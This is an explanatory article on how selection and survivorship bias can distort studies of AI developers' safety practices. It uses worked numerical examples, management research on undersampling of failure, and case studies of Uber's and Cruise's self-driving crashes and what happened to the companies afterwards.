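# Selection and survivorship bias in studies of AI developers and deployed AI systems

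## What are selection bias and survivorship bias in a study of AI developers?

Selection bias occurs when the way cases enter a study's sample makes its findings differ from what is true of the whole group its conclusion should cover. Survivorship bias is the selection bias that arises when researchers can see only the cases that have not failed, closed or left the market. Both affect research on AI developers, the companies and laboratories that build AI systems, because it mostly covers developers that are large, well known, still in business or willing to answer questions. Few researchers have measured these biases directly in studies of AI. The theory comes largely from epidemiology, where the same problem arises when patients drop out of studies or workers leave factories.

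A researcher might ask whether testing AI systems before release reduces serious accidents. Testing is the safety practice, meaning a measure developers take to reduce harm. Other safety practices include evaluation by outsiders and publishing a safety framework. Serious accidents are the outcome, which the practice is meant to change. The target population is every developer the answer should apply to, such as all companies that released an AI system in the past five years. The sampling frame is the list from which the researcher draws developers, and it usually covers fewer of them. For example, a directory of companies trading today omits every developer that has gone through an exit, which means closure, sale or withdrawal from the market. Most researchers lose track of a developer and its systems after an exit.

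The researcher then compares accidents among developers that tested with accidents among those that did not, often using the odds ratio. The odds of an accident are the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one, and the odds ratio divides the odds among testers by the odds among the rest. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means that testers had lower odds of an accident. As Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) summarise the epidemiology textbooks in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, selection bias makes the association among the selected cases differ from the association among all the eligible ones. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. Björk, Nilsson and colleagues (2020), in *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research*, found no consistent definition: some researchers count any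 failure to generalise, while others count only bias in the comparison inside the study. The broad meaning is more useful for studying AI developers, provided one keeps track of which claim the sample makes unreliable.

### Abraham Wald's aircraft

The standard example of survivorship bias is a story about bombers. In the popular version, American officers in 1943 want to armour the parts of their planes where returning aircraft have the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes with holes in their engines did not come back. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* compared this story with the historical record and found very little evidence for its best parts. Wald left eight technical memoranda from his time in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Casselman wrote that they contain no advice to the military.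 This is nearly right, but one sentence in the last memorandum says that such results can guide where armour is placed. There is somewhat better evidence for the officers' mistake. In a postscript, Casselman quotes W. Allen Wallis, who worked in the same group, recalling that the military leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits.

The memoranda are more instructive than the legend. In Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, one worked example has an invented mission of 400 planes, of which 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumed that hits account for all the losses and that earlier hits do not weaken a plane. Call the chance of surviving any single hit q. The planes that came back with one hit are then only a fraction q of those that would have taken exactly one, the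 planes with two hits a fraction q² of theirs, and so on. Undoing those losses has to give back the 40% of the mission that did not return unscathed:

0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.400

The solution is q = 0.85. Wald then estimated the chance of surviving a hit to particular parts of the plane. The engines make up 26.9% of the exposed area and would be expected to take about that share of the hits, but they account for only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. Multiplying 0.85 by the ratio of 19.3% to 26.9% gives a 0.61 chance of surviving an engine hit. The same calculation for the fuselage, with 34.6% of the area and 38.6% of the observed hits, gives 0.95.

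This result depends on the 26.9%, which does not come from the returning planes. Wald proved that data from those planes alone cannot determine both where hits fall and how deadly they are. If all the holes are in one area, bullets may never hit the other area, or every hit there may bring the plane down. So he took the distribution of hits from the areas of the parts, the spread of the enemy's guns, or trials with dummy bullets. He also knew how many planes had set out. Analysts later used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, according to the 1980 cover memo to Wald's memoranda. A researcher who starts from a directory of live AI companies may know neither how many developers started out nor the pattern of accidents among all of them.

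### Confounding is a different fault

Suppose the researcher does have every developer on the list, including the closed ones, and finds fewer accidents among those that tested. Testing may still have had no effect. A rich developer can pay for both tests and experienced engineers, who prevent accidents with or without the tests. Money is then a common cause of testing and of fewer accidents, and epidemiologists call the resulting error confounding. Hernán and colleagues give the example of people who carry matches. They get lung cancer more often than other people because smokers carry matches, but taking the matches away would not prevent the cancer.

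Confounding can exist in the full population, but selection bias, as Hernán and colleagues use the term, requires that the researcher look only at cases with a particular value of some variable that both the practice and the outcome (or causes of them) influence. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes the bias that can come from ignoring a common cause from the bias that can come from holding a common effect fixed. Adjusting for how much money each developer has would therefore not remove survivorship bias. The Society for Epidemiologic Research (2017) notes that not everyone separates confounding and selection bias so cleanly, and one label sometimes covers both. "Healthy worker bias" can refer to selection bias, when a study of a factory chemical follows only people still at work, or to confounding, when a study compares factory workers with the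 general public even though healthy people are more likely to get factory jobs in the first place. A study that compared established AI companies with software firms in general would have the same confounding problem, even if no company had ever closed.

### How survival can create an association

The mechanism can be drawn as a diagram of three boxes, labelled testing, accident and survival. The researcher wants to know whether an arrow runs from testing to accident. An arrow does run from testing to survival, because testing costs money and delays a release, or else wins over cautious customers. Another runs from accident to survival, because lawsuits and lost contracts close companies. Survival is therefore a collider, a variable that two others influence. Looking at only some values of a collider can create or change an association between the variables that influence it. A sample of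 companies trading today includes only one value of survival, so it can distort the association between testing and accidents.

Suppose that testing has no effect on accidents, but that a developer closes after a serious accident unless it can show customers and courts a record of testing. Every surviving developer that had a serious accident will then have tested, so testing looks dangerous. Suppose instead that testing uses up the reserves a company needs to survive an accident, so that developers that tested close after one and the others stay open. All the accidents left in the sample then belong to companies that did not test, and testing looks like perfect protection. Real cases will be milder than either. The direction and size of the distortion depend on how testing and accidents combine to affect survival, and some combinations produce no distortion. A population of 1,000 imaginary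 developers is enough to work this out.

Survivorship bias can arise even if accidents don't cause companies to close. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, HIV patients leave a treatment study because of the drug's side effects or because their illness worsens. Treated patients who stay despite the side effects were, on average, less ill to begin with, so the drug looks protective even if it does nothing. Careless management could play the same role as illness in a study of AI developers. If it causes both accidents and bankruptcies, and testing also strains a company's finances, then the surviving companies that test may be better managed than the other survivors and have fewer accidents for that reason.

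Randomisation, larger samples and complete records of current developers do not rule out selection bias. Hernán and colleagues point out that randomised trials remain exposed because people can drop out after randomisation. A regulator that assigned testing to developers by lot would face the same problem once some of them closed. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either, because a larger sample reduces chance associations but not those created by the structure of the sample. Björk and colleagues stress that some selection happens in the population whether or not anyone is studying it, so even a complete and accurate government register of AI companies now trading would contain only survivors.

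Epidemiologists once thought collider bias was a fairly weak effect. According to the Society for Epidemiologic Research, that changed when one paper proposed that the bias had reversed the sign of an association, which would explain a paradox that had puzzled perinatal researchers for decades. Björk and colleagues describe another possible case. Smoking raises the risk of rheumatoid arthritis, yet some studies of people who already have the disease find that smokers get worse no faster than non-smokers, or even more slowly. Nicotine may dampen inflammation, but studying only patients could produce the same pattern by itself. These medical cases show that the distortion can be large, but they provide no estimate of its size that applies to AI companies.

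### The claim decides whether there is a bias

Whether a sample is biased depends on what it is used for. A study that describes only the ten largest AI developers is not biased by leaving out small ones, because those ten are its whole target population. If eight of them publish a safety framework, the correct figure is 80%. But it would be false to report that 80% of all AI developers publish one if large developers do so more often than small ones. Descriptive claims go wrong in this way whenever selection into the sample is correlated with the practice being measured.

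The claim that safety frameworks reduce accidents among developers in general can be wrong in two ways. The effect may be real among the ten developers in the sample but unrepresentative of others, because a framework backed by a staff of fifty does more than the same framework at a company of six. Or the association among the ten may not be causal, because it comes from selecting on a collider. According to a rule of thumb from Björk and colleagues, selection generally has to involve both the practice and the outcome to distort a causal comparison inside the study. Selection that involves only one of them can still distort rates, and can stop a result from generalising where the effect varies between groups.

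Selection bias can distort associations between variables as well as rates, though people tend to worry about rates and trust associations. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, write that researchers in large health studies commonly accept that volunteers are unrepresentative but assume that the associations will still hold. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* explains that an association induced by a collider is a property of the sample rather than of the individuals in it. A study of hospital patients can therefore mislead about the causes of illness in those same patients, and a study of surviving AI developers can mislead about the survivors.

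Causal questions also need more care than they usually get when the practice being studied affects which developers survive. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) gives the example of a company that offers flexible hours to reduce sick days and studies the scheme among its current employees. The scheme affects both sick days and who stays, and people with chronic illnesses may stay only if they have flexible hours. The same problem arises with AI developers, where a regulator considering compulsory testing might want to know any of three quantities. These are the average effect on accidents across all developers that ever operated, the effect on developers operating now, and the difference in accident rates among surviving developers between a world where everyone had to test and a world where nobody did. Mathur and Shpitser call the third the net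 treatment difference. When testing affects survival, this difference generally mixes the effect on each company with a change in which companies are left, so it is not an effect on any fixed group. A raw comparison of today's survivors may not match any of the three.

### Four filters

Developers can be missing from a sample for reasons other than exit. Any filter affects a study through the selection probability, which is the chance that a developer or system with given features ends up in the sample. Four filters are especially relevant to AI research. The first is survival, which excludes developers and systems that have closed or left the market. The second is size or fame, which affects who appears on a list that a researcher has built from revenue, valuation or press coverage.

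Some developers decline a survey or withhold documents, and their absence can bias a study even if neither the practice nor the accident directly affects the decision to take part. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* gives a medical example, a study of exercise and heart health among visitors to health centres. Health-conscious people exercise more and are more likely to volunteer. Well-off people have healthier hearts and are also more likely to volunteer. Among the volunteers, health-consciousness and wealth therefore become linked, and so do exercise and heart health. In an AI survey, a safety-minded culture and a large budget could link the practice and accidents in the same way.

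Age differs slightly because it also affects how much a researcher can observe about the systems included in the study. A model released three years ago has had three years to cause a recorded accident, while one released last month has had only a month. This period is the system's time at risk. If newer systems get more testing, the more heavily tested systems can show fewer accidents simply because they have had less time at risk.

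## How does studying only survivors change what a safety practice seems to do?

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI developers, half use a safety practice, such as testing before release, and the two halves are otherwise alike. Over five years, 50 of the 500 users and 150 of the 500 non-users have a serious accident. The accident rates are 10% and 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points, so the practice cuts accidents by two thirds. The odds of an accident are 50 to 450 among users and 150 to 350 among non-users, which gives an odds ratio of 0.26. Equivalently, the odds are 3.86 times as high for non-users as for users.

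A researcher who arrives after the five years finds only the developers still in business, so their conclusions about the practice depend on which ones closed.

### Case A: only accidents close companies

In Case A, a developer that has had a serious accident has a 20% chance of surviving, whether or not it used the practice. Every other developer survives. Among users, 10 of the 50 with accidents survive, as do all 450 without one, so the researcher finds accidents at 10 of 460 surviving users (2.2%). Among non-users, 30 of the 150 with accidents survive, as do all 350 without one, so the researcher finds accidents at 30 of 380 (7.9%). The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5.7.

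This would matter to a regulator weighing the cost of a compulsory practice against the accidents it prevents. If all 500 non-users had adopted the practice, they would have had 100 fewer accidents. A regulator relying on the survivors' figures would expect about 29 fewer, and might reject a worthwhile rule.

The odds ratio, however, is still 3.86. The odds of an accident are now 10 to 450 for users and 30 to 350 for non-users, and the ratio is unchanged because closures removed the same share of accidents from both groups. The ratio of the two accident rates falls slightly, from 0.33 to 0.28, so the practice seems to cut accidents by 72% when it really cuts them by 67%. A researcher using the same data could therefore understate the practice's effect, slightly overstate it or get it right, depending on the measure.

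### Case B: the practice affects survival too

In Case B, the practice also affects survival in two ways. It costs money, so 20% of users close even though they never have an accident. It also gives a developer something to show customers and courts after an accident, so 60% of the users that have one stay open. Non-users have the same chances of staying open as before, 20% after an accident and 100% without one.

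Among the survivors, the researcher now finds accidents at 30 of 390 users (7.7%) and 30 of 380 non-users (7.9%). A practice that cuts accidents by two thirds looks useless because the sample is missing 120 of the non-users' 150 accidents but only 20 of the users' 50, and is also missing 90 users who had no accidents.

### The rule behind both cases

The two cases follow from one formula. Let a be the number of users with an accident and b the number without, and let c and d be the same numbers for non-users. The odds ratio among all developers is a/b divided by c/d, which is ad/bc. Now give each of the four groups its own chance of survival:

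- s₁ for users with an accident
- s₂ for users without one
- s₃ for non-users with an accident
- s₄ for non-users without one

The survivors number s₁a, s₂b, s₃c and s₄d. Putting these into the odds ratio and collecting the terms gives:

survivors' odds ratio = (s₁a × s₄d) / (s₂b × s₃c) = (ad/bc) × (s₁s₄ / s₂s₃)

The survivors' odds ratio is thus the true odds ratio multiplied by a ratio of four survival probabilities, which we can call the survival factor. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives a short proof for any kind of selection and describes the result as well known.

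The factor is easier to interpret when written as s₁/s₂ divided by s₃/s₄. The first ratio is a user's chance of survival after an accident divided by their chance without one, and the second is the same ratio for a non-user. In Case B, an accident lowers a user's chance of survival from 80% to 60%, a ratio of 0.75, and a non-user's from 100% to 20%, a ratio of 0.2. Dividing 0.75 by 0.2 gives 3.75, and multiplying the true odds ratio of 0.26 by 3.75 gives 0.97, which is almost no association.

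When survival depends only on accidents, as in Case A, or only on the practice, the factor is 1 and the odds ratio is unchanged. The factor is also 1 if both affect survival but their effects multiply. Suppose the practice cuts every developer's chance of survival by a fifth, and an accident cuts it by four fifths. Users then survive 16% of the time after an accident and 80% of the time without one, against 20% and 100% for non-users. Survival is a collider here, but the factor is still 1 and the odds ratio is correct. A critic therefore has to argue that an accident reduces survival proportionally more, or less, for developers that tested, and not just that testing and accidents both affect which companies last.

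The formula is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the reasons for the four probabilities. If careless managers cause both accidents and bankruptcies, the probabilities already reflect their influence. The formula does not correct for confounding, which can distort the odds ratio in the full population too. A list of surviving companies does not contain the four probabilities, so anyone who wants to correct or bound an estimate needs information from elsewhere.

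### Hidden, exaggerated and reversed effects

With a true odds ratio of 0.26, a survival factor between 1 and 3.86 hides part of the practice's benefit. At 3.86 the practice appears to have no effect, and above that it looks harmful. A factor below 1 exaggerates the benefit. The table adds two more invented cases, one in which the practice looks harmful and one in which its benefit is exaggerated.

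| Case | Users' survival (accident / none) | Non-users' survival (accident / none) | Surviving users with an accident | Surviving non-users with an accident | Survival factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | – | – | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | – | 0.26 |
| A: only accidents matter | 20% / 100% | 20% / 100% | 10 of 460 (2.2%) | 30 of 380 (7.9%) | 1 | 0.26 |
| B: effect hidden | 60% / 80% | 20% / 100% | 30 of 390 (7.7%) | 30 of 380 (7.9%) | 3.75 | 0.97 |
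| C: effect exaggerated | 10% / 100% | 40% / 100% | 5 of 455 (1.1%) | 60 of 410 (14.6%) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| D: effect reversed | 80% / 80% | 10% / 100% | 40 of 400 (10%) | 15 of 365 (4.1%) | 10 | 2.59 |

In Case C, the practice has drained the reserves of the developers that use it, so few of them survive an accident. Among survivors, the practice then seems to prevent 92% of accidents. In Case D, a record of testing protects a developer so well that an accident doesn't affect its survival, while nine in ten non-users close after one. Surviving users have more than twice the accident rate of surviving non-users, so an honest researcher could report that the practice causes accidents.

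The same can happen to a practice that has no effect. Its true odds ratio is 1, so the odds ratio among survivors equals the survival factor. With the survival chances in Case B, the practice would appear to nearly quadruple the odds of an accident. Jiang and Ding trace this kind of example to Berkson, who showed in 1946 that two unrelated diseases can be associated among hospital patients because of who gets admitted.

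Researchers who can't estimate the four probabilities may still know roughly how they compare. Jiang and Ding proved that if the practice and the accident both lower the chance of survival, and together they lower it by at least the sum of their separate effects, the survivors' odds ratio is either too low or correct. A costly practice can therefore look better than it is. If an accident lowers a developer's chance of survival by 60 percentage points, the practice lowers it by 20, and both together lower it by 80, the survival factor is 0.63 and the odds ratio falls from 0.26 to 0.16. A developer that has paid for testing has less money left to survive an accident, so the testers still in business are disproportionately those that never had one.

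A practice that wins customers has the opposite problem. It raises survival, while accidents lower it. If the two effects add together, or if the practice helps more after an accident, the odds ratio among survivors is either too high or correct. When it is too high, a protective practice looks less protective than it is. Case B fits neither rule because the practice lowers survival for developers without accidents and raises it for those with them, so the bias has to be calculated from the formula.

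In ordinary workplaces, safety seems to affect whether an organisation survives. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. Those that provided a safe workplace had significantly lower odds of survival and did not last as long. The organisations with the best prospects gained the most from not providing a safe workplace.

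This supports the idea in Case B that caution can put a company out of business, but it counts against the other assumption in these examples, that harm closes companies. In the Oregon data, businesses with injury claims were more likely to survive. According to Oregon State University's release, *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020), the researchers could not tell from their data why. The journal's publisher, INFORMS, was less careful and attributed the result to the cost of being safe in *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail* (2019). Worker injuries are very different from a serious AI accident, so whether unsafe AI developers exit is a separate empirical question. If they tend to outlast the safe ones, a sample of survivors contains too many accidents, and the signs in the rules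 above must be worked out again.

### Why risky practices look good among survivors

An accident either happens or doesn't, but many studies of companies measure outcomes that vary by degree, such as profit or growth. In those studies, survivorship bias can arise even when a practice has no effect on the average outcome. Jerker Denrell, a management scholar, made this argument in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn by watching other organisations, but the ones they can watch have survived a process that eliminated many others, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful. Denrell called this the undersampling of failure. He showed that a risky practice unrelated to performance in the full population can appear to improve performance among the survivors.

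Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that the idea came to him in a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought the same traits were "necessary in order to fail spectacularly". Someone who gives up early, or can't persuade anybody to invest, loses very little money.

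Suppose that 500 developers release their systems cautiously and 500 release them fast. Performance in both groups follows a normal distribution with an average of 0. The groups differ only in standard deviation, which is 1 for cautious developers and 2 for fast ones, because a fast release can win a market or end in disaster. Any developer whose performance falls below −1 exits.

For a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation σ and an exit threshold c, the average among survivors is:

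σ × φ(c/σ) / (1 − Φ(c/σ))

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. For fast developers, c/σ is −0.5, and the formula gives 2 × 0.352/0.691.

| | Cautious release | Fast release |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| Share that survives | 84% | 69% |
| Average among survivors | 0.29 | 1.02 |
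| Average among those that exited | −1.53 | −2.28 |

Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, state the general result that, with a fixed exit threshold, survivors' expected performance rises with the variance of performance. A wider spread produces more very good and very bad results, but the very bad ones drop out of the sample.

### Fast release against cautious release

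In this example, releasing fast doesn't improve performance on average, but it nearly doubles a developer's chance of closing, from 16% to 31%. A researcher who compares only the developers still operating can't see that added risk. They will find the fast ones ahead by 0.73 and may well conclude that caution hurts performance. A founder who copied the successful fast developers would take on the extra risk for no expected gain.

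The distortion grows if one looks only at outstanding developers. About 79 of the fast developers score above 2, compared with 11 of the cautious ones, so someone writing a book on what the best AI companies have in common would find that about seven in eight released fast.

Fast release can look better among survivors even when it is worse on average. If the fast developers' true average is lowered to −1 and everything else stays the same, half of them exit, but the survivors average 0.60, about twice the cautious survivors' 0.29. If their true average is −2, more than two thirds exit and the survivors average 0.28, about the same as the cautious survivors.

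The effect of studying only survivors depends on what "performance" means. If it means commercial success, studies of survivors will tend to exaggerate what a developer gives up by being careful, which is relevant to arguments that safety rules would hold a company back. This requires only that companies go out of business when they do badly enough. If performance means a developer's safety record, and a bad enough record closes the company, fast release will look safer than it is. However, the Oregon study gives some reason to doubt that companies that cause harm are more likely to close.

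Exit depends only on the outcome here, as it did in Case A. In that case, exit left the odds ratio unchanged but distorted the gap in accident rates. The researcher is now comparing averages, which this kind of exit can also distort.

The argument also applies to practices that disrupt a company. Organisations that have faced more competition tend to be more viable afterwards, and the researcher William Barnett attributed this partly to competition forcing them to learn and improve. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes an alternative, which Barnett himself had suggested, in which competition gives each organisation a random shock that is as likely to weaken it as to strengthen it. The weakened organisations fail more often, so the exposed organisations that survive are stronger on average than the unexposed ones, even though none of them has learned anything. An outside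 evaluation that led some AI developers to reorganise well and others to reorganise badly could gain a good reputation in the same way.

### Later tests

Denrell predicted that putting all of a company's resources in one place would look better among survivors than spreading them out. Conglomerates spread their resources across several unrelated businesses, and they fail less often than focused companies because one division's profits can pay another's debts. Economists have long wondered why investors seem to value conglomerates less.

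In *Survival and Value*, Altieri and Nicodano (2023) argued that survivorship bias explains why conglomerates appear to be worth less than comparable focused companies. They studied stock market data rather than management practices, but the mechanism is the same. Weak focused companies have already gone bankrupt and dropped out of the data, while weak conglomerates are still trading and pull down their group's average. In their sample of US firms, conglomerates were worth 9% less than comparable focused companies after the usual adjustments. The discount was 10% among the conglomerates most likely to survive and absent among those least likely to. It fell to zero when Altieri and Nicodano controlled for differences in the chance of default. Newly formed conglomerates, which had not yet had time to be filtered by survival, showed no discount distinguishable from zero.

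Firm age is one rival explanation. Borghesi, Houston and Naranjo (2007), in *Value, Survival, and the Evolution of Firm Organizational Structure*, found a conglomerate discount of about 8% and showed that part of it comes from comparing mature conglomerates with very young companies, which tend to have high valuations. Controlling for age shrank the discount by 15% to 30%. Altieri and Nicodano controlled for age throughout and still found their pattern, so age is at most part of the answer. Another theory is that a safer company transfers value from its shareholders to its lenders, which would also make safe firms look cheap. But as Altieri and Nicodano point out, that theory doesn't explain why the link between survival and value would change after a conglomerate forms. Their own test is weakened by its control for default risk, which uses each firm's risk six years earlier. Only firms with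 six years of records have that figure, and those firms are survivors too. Still, this is better evidence than a simulation because the data fitted several distinct predictions of their theory.

*Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) compared companies' long-run profitability with that of their peers, allowing for the results that chance alone could produce. Nine popular books on corporate success had used 209 of these companies as case studies, some as good examples and some as bad. Only nine of the 209 had performed significantly better than their peers. Of the ten companies with the strongest evidence of real superiority, the books mentioned only one, the drug maker Merck. So most of the companies on a list of admired ones can be there by luck. The study doesn't test whether risky practices put them there, and its authors acknowledge that it too is limited, because it covers only companies with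 at least five years of data.

Studying only the companies that have lasted longest can make luck a bigger problem, as Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed in *When More Selection Is Worse*. They simulated 50 firms, on average half of them skilled, whose performance was skill plus an amount of luck that each firm kept for life. In every period the worst 10% dropped out and new firms replaced them. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a distribution in which extreme values are much more common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards half. A firm needs extreme performance to last that long, and under that distribution extreme performance mostly reflects luck. The problem disappeared when firms drew new luck in every period. An AI developer whose position depends on one early success is closer to the version in which luck lasts.

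### Objections to Denrell's argument

In Denrell's model, weak companies exit, but performance doesn't always determine which real companies do. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens list reasons that other researchers have given for this. A founder with a good job offer may close a company that another founder would keep going, well-connected firms can survive for years despite being inefficient, and large firms have reserves to absorb losses. If exit were unrelated to performance, the distortion would disappear.

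If half of the developers below −1 in the example above stay in business, the false advantage of speed shrinks but does not disappear. The surviving fast developers then average 0.42 and the cautious ones 0.13, which reduces the gap from 0.73 to 0.28. Funding that protects only the fast developers can remove the false advantage entirely. If they have rich investors and exit only below −3, their survivors average 0.28, the cautious survivors still average 0.29, and the researcher correctly sees no difference. Before applying the argument to AI companies, a researcher would therefore want to know whether the fast ones are also the well-funded ones.

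The evidence on whether risk-takers fail more often is mixed. Hyytinen, Pajarinen and Rouvinen (2015), in *Does innovativeness reduce startup survival rates?*, found that innovative start-ups were less likely to survive, especially when the founder had more appetite for risk. Most earlier studies had found that innovation improved survival. Hyytinen and colleagues attribute this partly to measures of innovativeness that already reflected some success, and they used a measure taken beforehand. The same problem applies to studies of safety practices, because a researcher who classifies developers by their current testing programmes may be measuring which developers could afford to keep one.

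Cho and Orazem (2020), in *How endogenous risk preferences and sample selection affect analysis of firm survival*, came to the opposite conclusion about people. They used two long-running American surveys to compare people's attitudes to risk with the survival of their businesses. Among current entrepreneurs, those more willing to accept risk seemed in some analyses to exit more. After Cho and Orazem corrected for selection and for the effect of earlier business success on people's answers, exits fell steadily as willingness to accept risk rose. This challenges the assumption that bold founders run fragile companies. It is less of a challenge to Denrell's mathematics, which concerns how widely the results of a practice vary. A founder who tolerates risk may be slower to give up, and a cautious founder may release a system fast because an investor insists. The study also clearly shows that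 a sample of survivors can suggest the wrong direction for a relationship, though it shows this for exits rather than performance.

People who know about survivorship bias still seem to be misled by it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. The lead researchers' laboratory, CSSLab (2022), reported that participants acknowledged the examples were biased but still drew wrong conclusions from them. Denrell thinks language makes the problem worse. He told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it didn't, even when the behaviour was much the same.

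Evidence about a practice also becomes scarce when companies stay open but drop the practice because it didn't work, as Denrell pointed out in the same interview. In *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, Denrell and Kovács (2015) used simulations and the *New York Times* archive to show that researchers get biased estimates of what makes practices popular if they study only practices that were once popular. Someone who surveys the safety practices now common among AI developers likewise misses those that were tried and dropped. Following every company until it closed would not fill this gap unless the records also showed which practices each one had abandoned.

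The hardest objection to answer seems to be that Denrell's model shows only what could happen. Fast release may really improve a developer's average performance, and a survivor's success could come from that or from luck. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* defends chance as a proper explanation that researchers should test against data, not just use as a straw man. That is fair, but the test needs data on failed developers. Without those data, a gap of 0.73 between fast and cautious survivors could come from a practice that helps, does nothing or does harm.

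## Do unsafe AI developers and systems actually drop out of view?

Survivorship can distort a comparison of accident rates only if accidents are related to which companies close. In the Oregon workplace data, businesses with injury claims lasted longer, which is the opposite of what the argument that unsafe companies drop out would predict. Among AI developers, driverless car companies are the best ones to check, because government investigators report on serious crashes and California publishes a list of the companies allowed to test there. Uber and Cruise each had a serious accident, and neither is on California's list today.

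### Uber after the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also lists the unit's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, which the investigators attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The previous autumn, the unit had cut each test car's crew from two people to one.

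Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's permission to test. Uber's self-driving unit survived and returned to the road on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Two years later Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in a deal that valued it at $4 billion. It had been worth $7.25 billion in 2019, the year after the death, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020).

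By the time of the sale, the unit was expensive to keep. Business Insider put its 2019 losses at about $500 million on revenue of $42 million, and Transport Topics (2020) reported that Uber was cutting back after the pandemic reduced its revenue. The crash halted the unit's road testing for nine months and may have weakened it. But investors valued the unit highly a year after the crash, so it is hard to argue that the crash closed it.

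The timing of the unit's safety practices creates a different problem for researchers. Before the crash, the unit had nobody with a background in safety management. Afterwards it set up a safety department, put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away, and let any employee ask for testing to stop. It published a safety report in November 2018 and began work on a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four to five years. Someone surveying developers in 2019 would therefore have found a company with a safety department, a published safety report and a fatal accident. The accident led to the practices, but a researcher who didn't know the order of events could conclude that the practices contributed to the accident.

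Even for a company as well documented as Uber, the direction of the bias from losing it from the sample depends on when the researcher measured its safety practices. Judged by its practices before the crash, Uber is a non-user with an accident, so losing it makes the practices look less protective, whereas its 2019 practices make it a user with an accident, and losing it then makes them look more protective.

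The unit's people and technology moved to Aurora, which still tests in California. When it announced the deal, Aurora (2020) wrote that the unit had "built a strong safety culture", a year after the NTSB had called that culture inadequate. As the buyer, Aurora had reason to praise the unit, but the two judgments can both be right because the NTSB was describing the unit at the time of the crash.

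### Cruise after October 2023

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, is a closer match for the survivorship argument. In October 2023 one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian after a crash. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several legal grounds, including that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV's *GM Cruise Order of Suspension Driverless Testing*, Cruise had failed to disclose at a meeting on 3 October that the car made a pullover manoeuvre that may have injured the pedestrian further.

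Within days, Cruise grounded all its driverless cars (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It later admitted giving federal regulators a false record of the crash and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). In December 2024, 14 months after the crash, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

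GM (2024) attributed the closure to the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the crash. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, against revenue of less than $500 million. A researcher who classified closures by the owner's stated reason would count Cruise as a commercial failure. But the crash may have contributed to these commercial problems, because a suspension keeps cars off the road while competitors expand. GM might still have closed Cruise without the crash.

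Cruise lost its permits partly because of its conduct after the crash. It is a clear example of a company that failed to report an incident honestly, so it belongs in a study of whether honest reporting helps developers, but a study that sampled only today's operators would omit it.

A list of permits can also miss an exit while it is happening. During the suspension, Cruise was still allowed to test with a safety driver, so a list of companies with that permit could have shown Cruise as active when none of its driverless cars were running.

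### Who is left in 2026

According to the California DMV (2026), 26 companies were allowed to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver in October 2026, and in November four were allowed to deploy them: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. Some survivors are now very large. MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo has more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) counted 1,302 Tesla vehicles and 1,297 Waymo vehicles in the Texas public register on 11 November, though a registered vehicle is not necessarily in service.

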